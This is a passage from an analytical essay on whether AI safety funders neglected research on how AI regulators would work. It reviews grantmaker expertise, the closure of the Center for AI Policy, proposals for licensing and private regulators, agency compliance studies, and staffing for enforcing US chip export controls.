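Green-Lowe's explanation was that grantmakers fund what they know. He reviewed the public biographies of staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had spent some of those years trying to persuade people to adopt a position. He did not count time spent researching policy at a think tank.

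He found one clear advocacy expert, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience. He counted the borderline cases at 50% and the minor ones at 15%, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. On a similar basis he counted 19 academic-style researchers, including recent graduates. The people who award the grants therefore include 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert, close to the 3.6 among those who might receive them. He added that none of these funders' AI staff seemed to have worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation, and that the funders used no written scoring criteria for most governance grants.

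The match between the two ratios suggests bias, but could arise without it, because a young field made up mostly of researchers will supply mostly researchers to both its funders and its think tanks. Green-Lowe reached his conclusion by elimination, after satisfying himself that there was no objective reason to prefer research.

Some of those reasons are hard to dismiss. American donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations set up mainly to lobby, and many foundations find it difficult to support them at all, whereas research grants face no such obstacle. Clumsy advocacy can also turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, while failed research usually just wastes money and time. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy said that most of its money in the area had gone to developing talent and to basic research, rather than advocacy for particular measures, because it was unsure how large the risks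 from AI were, which ones mattered most and when they might arrive. It had written something similar in 2020. A staff member has also written that the funder was keen on advocacy but had needed time to build up people who understood it.

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his posts about grantmakers to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but none explained to his satisfaction how they judged political work with so few political experts. One warned that public complaints like his could make such experts harder to recruit. Hiring had already begun to change, with Open Philanthropy taking on a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview advertising for an AI policy expert that June.

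If Green-Lowe is right, urgency is a weaker explanation for any shortage of research on regulators. Grantmakers with a background in AI safety research would tend to recognise a good paper on AI risk but might struggle to judge a study of civil-service pay, whether or not they felt short of time. His census did not cover how many grantmakers had worked in a regulatory agency, which would be a more direct test.

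### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025, after about two years. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. The Center also promoted a model bill to license advanced AI. Three times, congressional offices accepted its edits to draft legislation. The edits gave a safety office more powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new authority to agencies able to use it. The Center was an advocacy group, but these edits dealt with how to build a regulator.

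The Center's defenders put some of the blame on the Center itself. A former employee conceded that it had hired too quickly, which left people in unsuitable jobs and gaps in technical expertise. Staff disagreed about the direction of the work, and two members of the founding team left early. One was a co-founder who had come to think that political change was harder than he had expected and that the Center was too weak to achieve its aims in time. The former employee gave these problems more weight after people who knew the funders said they mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

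Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal for donations were similarly divided. One warned of adverse selection. When every large funder has declined to fund an organisation, the commenter argued, they may know something outsiders don't, and they have strong reasons not to publish it. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted specific criticisms, such as a list of people the Center had offended, but that nobody had given him any. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, pointed to press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors, which could have made federal policy work look risky to a wealthy backer.

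The closure is poor evidence that funders refused to pay for advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Center more than once, and Open Philanthropy had made large grants to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The closure is also some evidence against the original criticism, since funders who wanted quick political results above all else would probably have kept paying for 400 meetings. The former employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of all AI safety money. Someone familiar with the funding, whom the former employee consulted, estimated the share at about 2.5%.

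### What the researchers were writing about

Funders could have paid for too much research overall and still too little on regulators, if most of it was about other subjects. Green-Lowe, an advocate, thought most governance research was "too abstract to offer much help in the political arena". He listed 11 policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail. Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, had noticed much the same gap in 2023, when he admitted that none of his 12 ideas was ready to implement.

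But Green-Lowe chose his examples of abstract papers to make a point. A fairer check is to take publications in the order institutes list them. The table below sorts 16 items from two institutes in the earlier sample of grants. Eleven are consecutive titles from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), dated late 2025 to mid-2026. The other five are commentary pieces that GovAI published between November 2024 and July 2025. The test for regulator research is the same one used for the grants, applied to titles and summaries.

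| Subject | AIGI | GovAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a regulator works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools and standards that a regulator could use | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Companies, investors and the design of AI systems | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| International and economic policy | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No item passes the strict test, but the four on tools and standards come closest. Two are about ways to verify what happens inside computing clusters and chip factories, and one is a research agenda for auditing models. The fourth is about what counts as the state of the art in managing the risks of general-purpose AI, which an agency would need to know before it could accuse a company of falling short. A generous coder would accept all four as regulatory science or technical capacity, which would raise the share from zero to a quarter.

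Sixteen items are too few for a reliable percentage, and a title may not mention a relevant chapter. Commentary is also only part of GovAI's output; its *Annual Report 2025* lists formal publications separately. Still, even on a generous reading, none of the titles is about how to staff an agency, set its deadlines and fines, or defend its decisions in court.

The institutes' own descriptions of their priorities are consistent with this. GovAI's director wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* that the institute's work was "only becoming more urgent", and planned new research teams on threat assessment and risk management, new career programmes and more work tailored to US policymakers. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) highlighted research on AI agents, cybersecurity and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

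However, IAPS planned to ask in 2026 how federal, state and private bodies should divide oversight, which is a question about the structure of a regulator. An earlier IAPS report described who should be told first, and by what process, when someone discovers that a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It made recommendations to governments as well as companies. A government office could use the report to design a reporting channel, so there is a good case for counting it as regulator research.

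Legal experts do not necessarily study agencies either. In August 2025, LawAI brought more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields to Cambridge. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, they discussed AI agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and proposals to require such agents in some settings. A regulator would eventually have to check whether an agent met that requirement, but the workshop focused mainly on how AI systems should relate to the law. LawAI has addressed regulators in its report on technical talent and its advice on the European AI Office.

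### Which kind of implementation

Several people in the field said in 2025 that it neglected implementation, by which they mostly meant something other than research on how regulators would function. Dickens's review *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put "implementation-focused policy advocacy and communication" first among the neglected areas. He meant drafting model clauses, including clauses on enforcement, and briefing legislators and regulators. The review cited quick estimates that such work received less than a tenth of the money that went to technical and policy research combined. Dickens, who spent three months on the review and acknowledged having no background in policy, relied on Green-Lowe's count for the balance between researchers and advocates. He also thought time was too short for more research to be the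 priority.

Nearly all of this happens before a law passes or while officials are still deciding what it should require. One reply to Dickens on an online forum came closer to the work of running a regulator. The commenter, an academic who sits on an OECD working group, described writing technical standards as slow work and said that large companies employ people full time to attend standards bodies such as ISO, while a few AI safety specialists fit the meetings in around research and teaching. The commenter added that the EU AI Office was still struggling to fill its posts and that people well placed to do this work found it hard to get funding. The proposed remedy was to pay people to take part, and whether anyone had studied how to recruit for the AI Office did not come up.

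The 2026 essay on political will came even closer. Its author wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, but the essay's short list of worthwhile research included which demands the AI Office should make of companies and which risk-modelling methods would let it enforce them.

More advocates might not have meant more attention to the regulator. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Leicht reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override and left out the draft's safety provisions. Leicht liked the draft but thought it would probably have failed anyway. Other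 supporters of AI safety had serious reasons to defend state laws.

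## Research on what form an AI regulator should take

Safety funders could answer the critic by pointing out that the research happened anyway, but who paid for each study matters as well as what it covers. If safety funders paid, they did not neglect the research. If universities or other donors paid, safety funders may still have neglected it, but their neglect did less harm.

Lawyers and policy researchers have written a good deal about how to design an AI regulator, and some started years before the largest funder began to stress urgency.

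### Legal form and mandate

In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a US agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban any. Sellers of certified systems would face limited liability for accidents, while sellers of uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm, however careful they had been. A year later Andrew Tutt, also a lawyer, proposed a stricter agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. It would keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed that they were safe and effective.

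Each design has an obvious weakness. Liability does little to deter a company that could never pay for the damage, which is a serious problem if the damage is catastrophic. Approval requires a reliable safety test, and none exists yet for general-purpose AI.

In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) asked what a new AI institution should do, which countries it should cover, and what staff and equipment it would need. The institution might coordinate other bodies, analyse gaps in policy, develop proposals, or investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules.

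These choices would affect an agency's daily work. An investigator that sees only public documents, or whatever a company volunteers, will find much less than one with a legal right to internal records. A body that coordinates all 27 EU member states would be representative but might react slowly in a crisis. Founding countries may expect a share of the jobs, which would make it harder to hire for expertise.

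Stix also considered the equipment a regulator would need. Without its own computing power and test facilities, a regulator may have to accept what companies tell it about the technology without checking. It can hire outside experts, but it needs staff who know what to ask them. New institutions are also hard to change once they exist, so a poor design could constrain policy for years, which is a good argument for doing this kind of research early.

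The study's main limitation is that it leaves out enforcement. Stix asked whether an investigator should also be able to reprimand offenders, but did not discuss how large penalties should be or who would hear appeals.

### Powers the US government already has

A government in a hurry might prefer to use existing law rather than create an agency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 LawAI memo, examines whether current US law would let the government license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. LawAI concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation, and ranked existing laws by how much they could contribute, with the Defense Production Act and export controls at the top.

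The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. The Act also lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil-service process and pay them more, which would help with recruitment, one of the hardest problems for an AI regulator. Companies that make safety agreements with the president's approval gain some protection from antitrust lawsuits, so they could share information about dangerous capabilities with less legal risk.

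The government had little experience of using the Act in this way. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, and its earlier industry surveys were one-off, whereas the 2023 order called for continuous reporting.

LawAI correctly forecast in a memo that the government would find new uses for export controls in overseeing AI, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. LawAI also identified a gap in these controls, which generally do not apply to software that anyone can download freely.

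Lawyers disagree about how much the Defense Production Act authorizes. LawAI's memo calls it legally dubious to argue that the Act covers only production and cannot support restrictions. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argued nearly the opposite, that the Act is meant to secure supplies and that a licensing scheme relying on it would be too exposed to lawsuits. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because LawAI was defending a duty to report while Mark and Scher were considering a power to block releases, and the Act might support only the former.

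Mark and Scher based their caution on recent Supreme Court decisions. Courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher concluded that no existing agency has the authority to restrict frontier models in general, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

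### Approval before release

Much of the work on a new regulator concerns approval regulation, under which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it. The usual precedents are drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A drug goes through laboratory studies, clinical trials and a review by the FDA, which continues to monitor it after it goes on sale. A reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence.

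For AI, an equivalent system could involve the regulator before training and again before release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave two reasons to start before training. Someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and companies often use models internally before releasing them. They thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous AI, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

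The AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the power of technology companies, published a study of the FDA in 2024. The study emphasised that the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market also lets it make companies produce evidence about the drug. An AI regulator would need such evidence even more, because so much of the knowledge about frontier models stays inside the companies.

In the same year, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well approval regulation would suit frontier AI and found several problems. A drug is a fixed product with a defined use, but it is hard to say where an AI model begins and ends once other companies have built on it. It is also impossible to reliably estimate the probability of the model's worst effects. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other kinds of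 AI regulation could make approval more workable.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) raises a related objection. Developers update their models almost weekly, so the model in use may soon differ from the one the regulator approved. The paper proposes regulating the company instead, including its security and research practices.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) considers how aircraft certification might apply to AI. It describes three of its recommendations as urgent for anyone who wants approval regulation within a few years, and advises governments to seriously pursue another four before they apply such a system to frontier models. This sequence supports the critic's view that some of the work cannot wait for a law.

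Mark and Scher answered several questions that a one-line permit rule leaves open. If courts treat AI models or their output as protected speech, a licensing system will need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government will have to justify each refusal. A company would probably be entitled to a hearing before losing its licence, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. Mark and Scher also suggested that licences should expire unless renewed, so that developers do not acquire a permanent right to sell a model. A drafter could put most of this straight into a bill, but would still have to set a deadline for licensing decisions.

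### Private regulators under public supervision

Hadfield and Ball both doubt that a government agency could keep up with AI on its own. They would have the government supervise private regulators, which would do most of the technical work.

Hadfield developed her version, called a regulatory market, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would first choose an outcome. For example, it could require that AI models make it no easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators licensed by the government would compete for AI companies as customers and decide which tests and procedures to require of them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to sign up with one of these regulators. The government would check whether each regulator's methods achieved the outcome, and could withdraw the regulator's licence if they did not.

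American stockbrokers work under a similar system. A private body called FINRA writes rules for them and can fine or expel those who break the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and supervises FINRA. However, FINRA has no competitors, and some scholars think it has come to resemble a government agency.

Ball would make participation voluntary. A government commission would license the private bodies, which would set standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This resembles Scherer's 2016 proposal, in which a company accepts certification in return for less liability.

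One worry is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a lax regulator would risk losing its licence and all its customers. Ball would penalise the customers as well, which would give them a reason to avoid lenient regulators. If a private regulator ignored serious failings at one company, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence, and every company it had certified would lose its legal protection.

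The commission's threat to revoke a private body's licence may be hard to carry out. If one body certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence over failings at one of them would expose all three to lawsuits, so the commission might well hesitate.

A different weakness of Hadfield's scheme is that the government can't always measure whether a private regulator is doing its job. It can count accidents to judge a regulator of self-driving cars, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether a test for dangerous knowledge worked. For the risks that most worry safety funders, officials would have to evaluate the tests themselves, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to spare them. Hadfield accepts that the government would still need technical capacity, but expects it to need a different kind, or less of it, than if it regulated AI companies directly.

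Ball also explained why he thought a central public regulator would struggle. AI companies would lobby it, and lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies could all press it to hold back AI products that compete with them. Congress might also underfund the regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support in both parties, but in 2025 Ball described it as short of money, dependent on outdated computer systems and facing a possible budget cut.

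He thought that philanthropists, by contrast, would be keen to fund AI governance, and that private regulators could easily raise private money. This might solve the budget problem, but a regulator that relied on a few donors would have to show that it was independent of both them and the industry.

Two of the three bills now before Congress to create an AI regulator would rely on independent verification organisations, so research on private regulators is directly relevant to a choice legislators are making.

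### How fast an agency could act

Mark and Scher worked out how long a US agency might need to issue one significant rule. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then normally has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as long as 180 days if the rule is complex, and the agency has to respond to the comments. The White House office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and respond to comments.

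An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher wrote that this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days with the final 60-day review. They feared that an AI regulator would need a new clearance each time it updated its safety requirements. By the time clearance came, the models the update was meant to cover might be out of date.

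They proposed that Congress exempt the agency from White House review, public comment and the paperwork rules. Agencies can already skip public comment when they have good cause, and a 2012 government audit found that they had issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts read this exception narrowly, so an explicit exemption from Congress would be safer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one court blocked a mask mandate because the health agency had used the exception improperly.

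Such exemptions let an agency skip public comment, which gives outside engineers a chance to explain why a proposed test would not work. Comments also help an agency defend a rule in court, where a judge can overturn it if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The federal government's 2026 arrangement for clearing new models gives some idea of how oversight works without these procedures, and members of both parties have objected to its secrecy.

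The 240 and 268 days are also sums of upper limits rather than measurements, so they cannot show how long a well-run agency would take. To learn that, legislators would need studies of how real agencies have performed.

### Staff, capture and the cost of an agency

Anderljung and colleagues thought a regulator would need expert staff to enforce its rules strictly. Without them, it would have to rely on companies for information, making it more likely to fall under the industry's influence (regulatory capture) and less likely to enforce its rules. Possible remedies included a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated, rotation of staff between roles, and regular reassessment of the rules with help from independent experts.

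This advice is sound but brief. The specific remedies against capture are in a footnote. In another footnote, the authors decline to say which agency should have the job, though they call the question very important. The 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such an agency might regulate, so they may have found it hard to agree on more. They also describe TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress, as a promising source of expertise but unlikely to be enough.

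The form of the rules also affects how many experts a regulator needs. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compared broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test. They recommended starting mostly with principles, because specific rules can quickly become outdated, and adding detail over time.

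Principles are harder to enforce than specific rules, though, because judging whether a company's own method is good enough takes much more expertise than checking whether it ran a required test. Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators currently have limited expertise, so their plan depends on urgently building up regulatory capacity, which the paper also recommends.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill to license advanced AI was more detailed. It provided for an office to set standards and included rules to protect the regulator from capture. The Center estimated the cost to the government at $60 million a year.

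Critics can test a figure like this much more easily than a request for adequate resources. Suppose an experienced engineer costs the government $300,000 a year in pay and overheads. The budget would then cover 200 engineers if the agency bought no computing power, or about 133 if computing took a third of the money. A critic could ask whether that many people could examine every frontier model before a deadline, and whether good engineers would accept the salary.

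The bill shows that writing a proposal can include designing an agency, so the two do not always compete for funding. Testing the design would still require separate research, such as comparing the agency's budget with those of regulators that do similar work.

### Rules and the institutions behind them

Despite these studies, Hadfield can point to a basic gap that supports her argument that the debate has concentrated on rules for AI and overlooked the institutions that make and apply them. In the United States, pesticides, medical devices and share offerings have to be registered with a government agency, but when she wrote, there was no such requirement for AI models.

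In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry of frontier models. Developers would confidentially report each model's size and training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. The government could quickly halt commercial use of a model that turned out to be dangerous by suspending its registration. The registry's staff would gain expertise that could later form the core of a full regulator.

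Registration would not require a model to meet any safety standard. It would also need technology that lets customers continuously confirm that a model is registered, perhaps each time their software uses it. And it is unclear whether the duty should extend to a business that downloads a model and runs it only for its own use.

Hadfield wants a similar register for AI agents, which can make purchases and sign contracts with little supervision. If an agent broke a contract, the other party could look up which person or company to sue.

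None of these ideas was new in 2026. Hadfield and Clark first wrote about regulatory markets in 2019, and the registry proposal was already three years old. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, but according to Hadfield, such institutions had still received little attention in the debate. If so, the ideas lacked advocates, which fits Green-Lowe's complaint better than the critic's complaint about a shortage of research.

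### Who paid for the work

The last column of the table gives the funder where one is known. Otherwise it gives the publisher or the authors' main institutions, which are weaker evidence of who funded the work.

| Question | Work | Date | Funder or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, reach and capacity | Stix | 2021 | Eindhoven University of Technology |
| Staffing and capture | Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 | GovAI, AI companies, universities and think tanks |
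| Existing US powers | *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* | 2024 | LawAI |
| Lessons from the FDA | AI Now Institute | 2024 | AI Now Institute |
| Principles or rules | Schuett and colleagues | 2024 | GovAI and RAND |
| Licensing, in a model bill | Center for AI Policy | By 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among the Center's backers |
| Voluntary private regulators | Ball | 2025 | Mercatus Center, Fathom and Foundation for American Innovation |
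| Legal risk and agency speed | Mark and Scher | 2025 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative |
| Registries and regulatory markets | Hadfield | 2026 | Johns Hopkins University |

Some of this research received AI safety funding. Mark and Scher thanked the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety organisation, for financial support. GovAI, LawAI and RAND have all received money from Open Philanthropy or its main partner, although none of the recorded grants was specifically for the studies in the table. GovAI's general support grant in the earlier sample came in 2025, after both papers its staff led. Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commented on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which shows that they were interested in the subject but not that they funded the work.

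A grant labelled as training could produce research on regulators. For example, Mark wrote most of his paper with Scher while he was a research fellow and Scher was his mentor.

Universities and think tanks outside the safety community produced much of the rest, so both versions of the funders' reply are partly right. The dates are also evidence against simple crowding out. Most of these works appeared in 2023 or later, as concern about rapid AI progress grew, and several cite that progress as a reason to prepare regulators. However, these are a few studies chosen for their subject, so they cannot show how many more there would have been if funders had felt less rushed.

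Researchers have given legislators several detailed options for an agency's legal powers and for the choice between public and private regulators, along with good advice on how to defend a permit refusal in court. They have written much less about how many inspectors an agency needs, what it should pay them, how large its fines should be and how long a permit decision should take. Someone drafting a bill today would find little help in working out, for example, whether forty inspectors could examine a frontier model in 90 days. The Center's estimate of $60 million is a rare attempt at a budget.

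## Studies of how agencies carry out and enforce AI policy

Researchers can learn how many inspectors an agency needs and how long its decisions take more easily from working agencies than from designs for new ones. Some have studied how US agencies carry out existing AI policy, but they have mostly looked at how the government manages its own AI. The closest available evidence on enforcement against companies comes from US export controls on AI chips.

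### A search for proof of 45 requirements

In late 2022, three Stanford researchers checked whether federal agencies had met their legal requirements on AI. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) covers a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers divided these into 45 requirements, such as publishing a report by a set date, and looked for public proof that agencies had met each one.

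Their headline finding was that they could verify fewer than 40%. The detailed results are worse, at about 27%:

| Law | Verified | Unknown | Not done by the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI leadership (2019) | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Order on trustworthy AI (2020) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

These counts follow from the paper's percentages. Its text gives 11 verified requirements instead of 12, and its table seems to have two column headings swapped.

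Agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The government's personnel office was supposed to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. Such an estimate would be useful to anyone trying to staff an AI regulator.

The 26 unknown cases are not necessarily failures, because an agency may have done the work without publishing it, and many of the requirements had no deadline or did not call for a public document. A missing document can also mean that an agency had nothing to report. The 2020 order required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses but gave no instructions for agencies that had none.

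To avoid counting agencies that had no AI uses to report, Lawrence and colleagues looked at 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI. Of these, 23 had published no list of their uses. The Department of Homeland Security left Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition system off its list, even though the system had a public website. A missing document is therefore strong evidence that an agency failed to comply if the law required publication and the agency had something to publish, and weak evidence otherwise.

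Agencies could sometimes act quickly once someone was checking. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, an early version of the study, came out in December 2022. By the time of the 2023 paper, at least eight agencies had posted a list or an explanation. The researchers did not claim to have caused this.

One requirement did concern the regulation of companies. The 2019 order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans covering their legal authority over AI, the information they collected from companies and any rules they might make. Of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought the order covered, five published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes, more than 32 collections of information about AI and four planned regulatory actions. Its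 plan was probably more detailed because the department includes the FDA, which already had a plan for regulating medical devices that use AI.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. For example, the White House had never said which agencies had to publish these plans. Few comparable studies exist, so the researchers acknowledged that agencies might be just as slow to follow orders about other subjects. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder, so it doesn't show what AI safety funders did or didn't support.

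### AI officers, plans and budgets

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same Stanford group, examined a newer set of orders using public records up to October 2024 and interviews with officials. The group did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

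Researchers found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published either a plan for following the government's rules on AI or a statement that they did not use it. This doesn't show an improvement over the five earlier plans, because those were about regulating AI in the economy and the new ones were about an agency's own use of it.

The new orders also required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Of 266 agencies, 80 had publicly named one, and 89% of those officers already had another senior job. Only one agency had hired its officer from outside government. About 65% of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department's request for $435 million, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office, which is less than the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for one engineer.

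Many of the plans had little detail. Of 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked. In interviews, some officials defended giving the job to someone who already had another role, because deadlines were tight and money was short. The researchers warned that short deadlines could encourage "compliance theater", according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, a news account of the study.

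The study appeared in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order behind these requirements. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for agencies in that order. The White House has since issued new guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. The findings about part-time officers may still apply, but research on implementation can become outdated quickly when a government changes.

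### Using AI, following orders and regulating companies

Readers can easily overestimate how much research exists on AI regulators, because studies of quite different subjects have similar titles. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), also written for the Administrative Conference, is about agencies that use AI to enforce other laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, uses machine learning to look for insider trading. Karanicolas examined whether such tools treat people fairly, not how to inspect an AI company.

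The Stanford studies are mainly about whether agencies follow orders about AI. They also provide evidence about government capacity, since an agency that can't name an AI officer on time may struggle with harder tasks. But an agency could follow every order and still be unable to judge a frontier model's safety tests.

Very little of this evidence is about agencies regulating AI companies. The five published plans are about this, but they describe powers and intentions. California's frontier AI law has prompted some advice, including the Carnegie Endowment report and a September 2026 paper by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, listed among Stanford HAI's publications. Reich and Mulligan advised the state's technology department on carrying out the law's transparency requirements. Their paper is research on regulators, but the law is too new for anyone to have measured how well it works over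 several years.

### The bureau that enforces chip controls

Export controls have a longer record. In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these rules, along with those on all other "dual-use" exports, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the bureau's 2024 resources at fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million.

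Controls on chips are a strong test of the critic's claim because they affect who can train frontier models, which gives AI safety funders reason to care about them. If urgency had made those funders lose interest in a rule once the government adopted it, we would expect them to have funded little of the research on enforcing these controls.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) has the best staffing figures. The bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the new positions went to an office that screens foreign communications technology, which is separate from export controls. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, while the office that handles licences and writes rules went from 217 to 218. About 9% of all positions were vacant at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

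The bureau processed 41,446 licence applications in 2021, according to CSIS's 2022 study *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. With about 218 people in the licensing office, that is roughly 190 applications each. It took an average of 26 days to issue a licence. The October 2022 rules on chips and AI were expected to add at least 1,600 applications a year, enough work for about eight more people at that rate.

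The ratio shows that an existing agency's records can supply such numbers, but an AI regulator could not simply copy it. Checking a shipment is usually much simpler than examining a frontier model, other departments help the licensing office review applications, and the office has other duties.

The bureau once did more careful work of this kind itself. In 2016 it measured which tasks its staff performed, how often, and how long each took, as the basis for a five-year budget strategy. GAO found no mention of the strategy in budget requests for 2018 to 2022, the years it was meant to cover. Officials could not say whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees involved had left. The bureau has not made a comprehensive long-term staffing plan since.

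The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that the bureau's enforcement agents average 26 cases and another 19 leads each, far more than agents at comparable agencies. The bureau was asking for money, so it had an interest in emphasising heavy workloads.

For its 2022 study, CSIS interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials, and found that the bureau's tools were poor. Analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main trade database was so unreliable that running the same search twice could produce different records. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. Former officials said that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one might take years.

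The study recommended an extra $44.6 million a year: $25 million for technology and analysts, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for secure office space. Because the total is itemized, critics can challenge each part separately.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two staff who spoke Mandarin.

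The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. In 2023 the same researchers had put even odds on more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. That is less than a tenth of their later figure. They also write in one passage that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, although their range starts at 10,000. Still, an agency has a serious problem if it can't tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips were smuggled.

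### Who paid for the enforcement studies

| Study | Main subject | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2022 | Tools, staff and the cost of improving them | Schmidt Futures and Accrete AI |
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | Scale of smuggling and ways to reduce it | Open Philanthropy |
| GAO, 2025 | Staffing, planning and licence reviews | US government |

The largest AI safety funder therefore paid for one of the three. Schmidt Futures is a borderline case. Its founder, Eric Schmidt, also funds Schmidt Sciences, which makes some AI safety grants, but the 2022 study was about national security and barely covered catastrophic risk from AI. Accrete AI is a software company, and the study urged the government to spend more on the general kind of software the company sells.

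The Center for a New American Security published Grunewald and Fist's paper in collaboration with IAPS, where Grunewald worked. IAPS had received general support from Open Philanthropy, which is evidence against a blanket claim that safety funders ignored enforcement. A count of grant descriptions can miss work supported this way.

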